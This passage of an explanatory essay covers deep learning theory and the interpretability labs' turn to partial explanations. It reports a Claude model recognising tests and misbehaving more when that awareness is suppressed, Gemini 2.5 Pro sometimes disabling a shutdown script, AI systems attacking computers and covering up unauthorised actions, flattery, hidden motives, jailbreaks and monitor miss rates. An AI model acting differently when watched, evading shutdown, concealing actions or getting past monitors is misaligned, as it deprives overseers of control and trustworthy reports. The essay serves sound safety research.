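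Rahimi took his examples from everyday practice. A colleague had reported that a network's error rate in classifying images jumped from under 25% to about 99.9% after someone changed how a popular software library rounded numbers. Rahimi also mentioned batch normalisation, a widely used technique that rescales the numbers inside a network during training. Its inventors said it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift", a change in the inputs each layer receives as the earlier layers learn. Rahimi objected that nobody had shown this.

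The objection was a good one. A year later, in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) added noise to networks that used batch normalization, making the shift worse. The networks still trained about as well as before. The researchers proposed instead that batch normalization makes the error change more smoothly as the weights change, so each training step is a better guide to the next. Engineers had been using a technique that worked with an explanation that was probably wrong, much as surgeons had once done with breast cancer, but batch normalization stayed in use without its original explanation.

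Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, publicly rejected Rahimi's comparison, replying that engineers have often built things before anyone had a theory of them. The telescope came before the theory of optics, and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He also thought the complaint was dangerous, because researchers had once abandoned neural networks for more than a decade over their weak theory, even though the networks worked.

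Rahimi wanted more simple experiments and simple theorems that show why a technique works, and the study of batch normalisation is a good example of what such work can achieve. LeCun was right that a lack of theory is a bad reason to give up on a method, but Rahimi had not asked anyone to give up on neural networks.

Nguyen distinguishes three kinds of rigor. Conceptual rigor is clarity about terms such as "intelligence". Epistemic rigor is the ability to reproduce, predict and explain results. Operational rigor is making systems perform reliably through testing, monitoring and careful design. When an aircraft engineer tests a wing, theory already constrains how the wing will behave. In AI, Nguyen writes, operational rigor "substitutes for" prior understanding rather than deriving from it.

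This works unusually well in AI because developers can use the same number to measure a system and to improve it. Doctors can't try thousands of versions of a treatment on patients and keep the one with the best score. But the results in AI depend heavily on which score developers use. Chatbots trained on people's approval learn to flatter, for example, and a slightly different choice of tests can change which method seems best.

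Nguyen doesn't think the present balance is permanent. Early AI programs that followed explicit rules were easy to understand but failed outside narrow settings. Later statistical methods had good theory behind them, but larger models often did worse on new data. Deep learning improves with scale but is much less well understood. Nguyen thinks that making a highly capable system safe reverses the priorities, because safety depends on what the system must never do, including under conditions nobody has tested.

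The charge of alchemy doesn't fit scaling laws well, because they are precise, other researchers can check them, and they make predictions that could fail. As Nguyen notes, they have held over many orders of magnitude, although their exact form is still under revision. Prediction is one part of epistemic rigor, but scaling laws don't explain why the improvement they predict occurs.

### Why the curves might be smooth

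Several theories try to explain why loss follows a power law. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, start from the number of independent ways in which the data vary, d. A network with N parameters is like a person who approximates a curve with about N straight pieces. When d is 1, twice as many pieces make each one half as long. The gap between a short straight piece and a smooth curve shrinks with the square of the length, so it falls to a quarter, and the squared error falls to a sixteenth. When the data vary in d ways, halving the pieces in every direction takes 2^d times as many. The loss therefore falls as

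N^(−4/d)

An exponent of 0.076 would mean that d is about 53. The theory explains why language models improve so slowly as they grow, since text varies in many more ways than a simple curve does. Sharma and Kaplan tested the theory on artificial data whose dimension they could set, and the exponents changed roughly as predicted.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) offer a different reason in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suppose that a model learns separate skills, each all at once, starting with those it needs most often. For example, suppose the first skill is needed in 1/2 of cases, the second in 1/6, the third in 1/12, and the kth in 1/(k(k + 1)). A model with the first nine skills then fails in 1 case in 10, and a model with the first 99 fails in 1 in 100. The average error falls smoothly even though the model learns each skill all at once.

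If this theory is right, it also explains why scaling laws reveal so little about particular errors. One can calculate, without knowing what the hundredth skill is, that 1% of cases will remain after the first 99. Michaud and colleagues saw this pattern in small networks trained on many artificial tasks at once. The theory is harder to test in language models because nobody has a list of their skills.

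Both theories produce power laws, so finding another power law doesn't favour either. Researchers have to test the theories' other predictions, such as how the exponent depends on the data or whether skills really appear suddenly. The same problem came up with the tiny XOR network, where thousands of explanations fitted the same behaviour.

A theory of very wide networks has been useful in practice. Nguyen counts it, along with scaling laws, among the few frameworks in deep learning that predict well beyond the cases tested. Suppose a unit adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight. The weights start out random, so the terms mostly cancel and the total grows only in proportion to √n. During training, the changes to the weights tend to push the total in the same direction, so their combined effect grows in proportion to n. If every weight changes by a similar amount at each step, as in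 the most common training methods, a network 100 times wider needs a learning rate about 100 times smaller to keep that effect the same.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) used this reasoning in *Tensor Programs V* to choose settings for large models by experimenting on small ones. They tuned a model with 40 million parameters and transferred the settings to one with 6.7 billion. The large model outperformed the published GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as training the large model once. Without the theory, the best learning rate for the small model would have been a poor guide to the best one for the large model.

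Simon and colleagues see results like these as early parts of learning mechanics, the scientific theory of deep learning that they expect. They point to networks simple enough that mathematicians can calculate their whole course of learning, such as deep linear networks, which have many layers but leave out the fixed rule that each unit normally applies to its total input. They also cite limits such as infinite width as evidence. In their view, the field has moved from asking what networks can do in principle to describing and predicting what real ones do.

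A theory of this kind would address part of Rahimi's complaint, because engineers could derive settings that they now find by trial and error. It could also show when a scaling law is about to fail, which a fitted curve cannot do. But it would describe averages, so a doctor or judge who wants to know why a model gave a particular answer would still need a different explanation.

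## Two laboratories scale back the aim of complete explanation

In April 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant" of how powerful AI systems work. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he set the company a goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. By December 2026, the interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind no longer put full explanation first. Both now look for partial explanations that can make models safer soon.

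### An MRI for AI

Amodei's best argument for looking inside models is that a model that deceives people may also deceive its testers, who normally observe only what it does. Amodei compares such tests to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The essay adds that developers can find jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards, only by trying them out, but might block them systematically if they could see inside the model. It also points out that in areas such as mortgage lending, the law sometimes requires an explanation that nobody can give for a neural network.

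Amodei hoped for an "MRI for AI", a scan that would very likely reveal a wide range of faults, including a tendency to lie or seek power. He bet strongly that it would exist within five to ten years but thought extremely capable AI might arrive in 2026 or 2027. The essay therefore called for more researchers, rules that make companies disclose their safety practices, and limits on chip exports to China, which might allow more time for the research. Anthropic had found 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but suspected that even a small model contains a billion concepts or more.

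A scan of this kind doesn't require a complete explanation. Doctors can find a tumour with an MRI without understanding the whole body. Amodei wrote that every advance in interpretability helps.

Interpretability tools used to check a model must be kept independent of its training. In a footnote, Amodei compares interpretability to a test set, the examples that developers hold back from training. If developers train a model until its scan shows no problems, the training may hide the problems from the scan without removing them. Amodei therefore advises against training production models on the results of interpretability tools, and even against consulting the tools too often during training. Goodfire took this risk when it used probes to train Gemma.

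### Whether a short explanation exists

A month later, in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued that years of work on mechanisms had failed to provide insight into what AI systems do. They blamed "a flawed foundational assumption" that a complex system must have a mechanistic explanation short enough for people to understand. They prefer to study models from the top down, starting with large-scale patterns and behaviour instead of single units and circuits.

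Weather forecasting illustrates the kind of explanation they have in mind. Dowek observed that nobody can assemble the millions of steps in a forecast into an explanation. But meteorologists can still explain tomorrow's rain by pointing to an approaching front, without tracking every molecule of air.

The claim that the field had produced no insight was too strong. Two months earlier, Anthropic's researchers had used attribution graphs to explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku invents some answers, so a single behaviour can have a short explanation even if the whole model has none. But the method worked well on only about a quarter of their prompts, which is roughly what Hendrycks and Hiscott would expect. The Alignment Research Center would instead accept explanations too long for people to read and let an algorithm use them.

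The top-down approach also looks inside the model. A probe for invented names, for example, reads a model's activations without tracing any circuit. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about which level to study, and the best way to settle that is to see which level gives useful results.

### Google DeepMind's results

Neel Nanda, who had worked out how a small network adds modulo 113, leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In December 2025 the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from complete reverse-engineering because progress had been disappointing, both in its own work and elsewhere.

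Much of the disappointment came from sparse autoencoders, which the team had studied for much of 2024. A sparse autoencoder approximates a model's activations as a mixture of a few features from a large dictionary. The team had measured progress by the error in this approximation. The error shrank, but nobody knew how small it had to be or what a slightly more accurate dictionary could be used for.

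Practical tests were more informative. The team had predicted that a classifier built from readable features would handle unfamiliar data better, but it mostly didn't. Attempts to use these features to make models forget things also went badly. The dictionaries were still good at revealing things nobody was looking for, such as the known-name features in Gemma, found in a project the team had supervised.

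The team's main example of success came from Anthropic. In Anthropic's existing tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour had fallen to 0% before its release, but the model had also become good at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic looked for a direction in the model's activations that correlated with being tested. One way to find such a direction is to subtract the activations for a prompt that doesn't suggest a test from those for a similar prompt that does. When the researchers subtracted their direction from the model's activations during the tests, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%.

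A single pair of prompts gave the best results, outperforming sparse autoencoders, without anyone needing to know how Sonnet recognised a test. The 8% figure is less certain than it looks. Google DeepMind warns that it is hard to show that behaviour changed because the model stopped suspecting a test rather than because of a side effect. Several other directions stopped Sonnet from mentioning tests without making it misbehave more.

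In another case the team explained a model's behavior without examining its internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of math problems when it learned that it would be shut down before it had finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that two conflicting instructions had confused it, though the behavior might look like self-preservation. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over the problems, the model always complied. Their explanation is causal because it correctly predicted the effect of changing the instructions.

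The team now recommends trying simple methods first and judging every project by a proxy task, a test on today's models that stands in for a future problem. In one such task, one group trains a model to have a hidden goal and another tries to discover it. Proxy tasks can also mislead, because a lie detector that reacts only to the thought "I should lie now" would pass an easy test but miss more careful deception.

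Lindsey is warier of letting such tests guide research from the start and prefers to use objective tests as a final check. The work on Sonnet began with curiosity about what would happen if the model thought it was in real use. Google DeepMind accepts that this approach has worked well for Lindsey's team, which has early access to new models.

These results are good evidence against relying on sparse autoencoders, but weaker evidence against complete explanation in general, because another method might succeed. The team also gives more general reasons for doubt. For instance, when researchers disable one part of a model, other parts often compensate, so the experiment doesn't show what the disabled part normally does. The team still regards full reverse-engineering as one reasonable bet among several, and would judge it by what people can do with the results.

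### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's team announced its own change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to reach, and the team now gives more weight to research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing models at other levels of detail.

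Safety work had also become more urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Reading the written reasoning was enough to explain Gemini's behaviour in 2025, but it will become less useful if models do more of their reasoning without writing it out.

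AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. After such an incident, investigators want to know what the model was responding to when it acted, and they don't need to know how it does arithmetic or writes poetry.

### Turning activations into sentences

The team has had more success with tools that translate a model's activations into text. Earlier tools of this kind learned from examples with known answers. *LatentQA*, for instance, describes a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. This training works only where researchers can label the activations, and they don't know the right label when a model has a suspicion it doesn't state.

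Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to describe a model's activations without labels. They make two modified copies of the model. The first receives an activation from the original model and describes it in words. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original activation.

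The score for a reconstruction is

1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

A score of 0 means the descriptions are no help, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. If always guessing the mean gives an error of 10 and the descriptions reduce it to 3, the score is 0.7. The trained systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

A high score doesn't prove that the descriptions are true. In principle, the two copies could develop a private code in which "rabbit" stood for something unrelated to rabbits. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries of text, then penalised them for drifting too far from normal language. They also checked the descriptions in several other ways.

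In one check, the researchers edited a description to see whether the model's behaviour changed to match. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house", reconstructed an activation from each version, and pushed the model in the direction of the difference between the two activations. With a strong enough push, the model stopped ending the poem with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house". The change worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd.

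The researchers could check descriptions of suspicions about being tested only by seeing whether they varied as expected. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of such suspicion in 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and in 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations with users. Making the tests more realistic also lowered the rate of suspicion in them. One would expect this pattern if the tool detects real suspicion, though it might partly be detecting text that looks like a test.

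In the most demanding check, AI auditors had to work out a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, without seeing the training data responsible for it. The motive led to dozens of strange habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe and asking for tips. The auditors succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the new tool. Without it, they succeeded in less than 3%, even when they had other interpretability tools.

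The tool has also helped researchers fix a fault. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model kept representing the user as a non-native English speaker. This led the researchers to training examples that paired questions translated into English with answers left in the original language. The cause was in the data, as with Amazon's recruiting tool, but here the researchers found it by examining the model's internals.

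Lindsey writes that Anthropic now uses monitors based on tools of this kind in production, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. One reason for caution is that the descriptions contain invented facts, such as the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which one description quoted from a text that didn't include it. People can catch that kind of mistake by reading the text, but they have no similar way to check a claim about the model's reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right even when details are wrong, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs over several neighbouring words. They look for themes and confirm them by other methods.

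The computation required is another obstacle. The tool writes hundreds of tokens about each activation, so in May 2026 Anthropic considered it impractical for reading every part of a long conversation or for large-scale monitoring during training. Simpler tools may help. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens" that reads out the concepts a model represents at an intermediate layer. It needs only one fixed linear calculation per layer, but it doesn't produce whole sentences.

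### The case for continuing

Some researchers think the laboratories are scaling back just as full explanation is becoming more realistic. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire made this case in October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argues that researchers gave up on single units too early. They had found units that responded to apparently unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars, and concluded that networks with too few units pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata thinks most of these mixtures have an ordinary explanation. For example, the responses of one unit in a language model look arbitrary until one sees how they developed. The unit first responded to "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

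In a preliminary study of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of units had one main job and another 7% had two related jobs, counting each unit's positive and negative outputs separately. These figures depend on how weak an activation is counted and on what is considered a single job. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the units in a language model. A more systematic follow-up to the Qwen study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), found that units are predictable and that short descriptions fit them. In a response, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises the work but points out that nobody outside the leading laboratories can tell whether it applies to those laboratories' unpublished designs. OpenAI was interested in the research,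 and The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* that the company had discussed buying Goodfire or working with it.

Cammarata's results are hard to reconcile with the finding by Zimmermann and colleagues that the units of modern image classifiers were no easier to understand than those of GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1. Cammarata changed GoogLeNet's design and reports that at least 99% of the units in its last layer became easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. The two studies used different networks and different tests. Running Zimmermann and colleagues' picture test on Cammarata's networks would show how much of the disagreement is real.

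Even if nearly every unit has a clear meaning, those meanings are only part of an explanation. Nanda and colleagues, for example, also had to work out how the waves in their network's units combine to give the right sum.

Other researchers want a mathematical theory. According to Spektrum, Fields Medalist Jacob Tsimerman gave up mathematical research in 2026 to work on AI at OpenAI and drew harsh criticism for it. In *We Don't Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help*, published in Time on 30 November, Tsimerman (2026) calls mathematics critical to understanding the foundations of a technology in a "precise, reproducible, and rigorous way".

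An older essay, *On Developing a Mathematical Theory of Interpretability*, suggests that methods which succeed on small models may never become reliable on large ones without a much more general theory. It takes algebraic topology as a precedent. Mathematicians in that field spent years turning intuitions about shapes into exact definitions. The definitions look remote from those intuitions, but they led to tools that work on shapes nobody had studied before. A theory of neural networks might similarly have to begin with questions that seem to have little to do with safety.

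The essay concedes that such work is slow and may be useful only if powerful AI is still far away, and that networks may not be as well suited to mathematics as the physical world is. A commenter adds that deep learning theory has mostly explained results after the fact. The objection about speed is weaker now that Alpöge has proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help. However, the hypothesis was already an exact statement, whereas in interpretability somebody must first decide what a theory should prove. The Alignment Research Center has run into this problem, since it still has no clear definition of "mechanistic".

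### When a partial explanation is enough

Whether a partial explanation is enough depends on what people want to do with it. To repair a known fault, they need evidence that the repair works on cases they didn't use to find it and doesn't cause new faults. The explanation of Gemini's behaviour passed a test of the first kind when the model complied with the clarified instructions. For that purpose, the explanation could leave out everything else about Gemini.

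A monitor has to catch faults nobody has seen yet, so the evidence for it has to include how often it misses them. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) describes systems at Anthropic and Google DeepMind in which probes that take little compute check for dangerous requests and pass suspicious ones to a language model. In Google DeepMind's tests, existing jailbreaks succeeded more than 1% of the time with every method. A company can use such a figure to decide whether the monitor is good enough for a given danger, even if nobody knows exactly what the probes respond to. To show that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of cases, testers need about 300 planted cases and no misses, because a monitor that missed 1% would have only a 5% chance of catching them all. The planted cases also have to be as well disguised as real ones.

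Declaring a model free of hidden motives is much harder. Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden motive, and that an audit detects 15% of them with no false positives. If the audit finds nothing, the chance that the model has a hidden motive falls only from 10% to 8.6%. With a detection rate of 90%, it would fall to 1.1%. Researchers can measure the detection rate by planting motives, as they did with Haiku, but motives that arise on their own may be harder to find than planted ones.

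The measured detection rate also applies only while the tool is independent of training. If developers use an audit to choose which version of a model to keep, they may end up with the version best at passing it. They would then need to measure the rate again on models that had been through the same selection.
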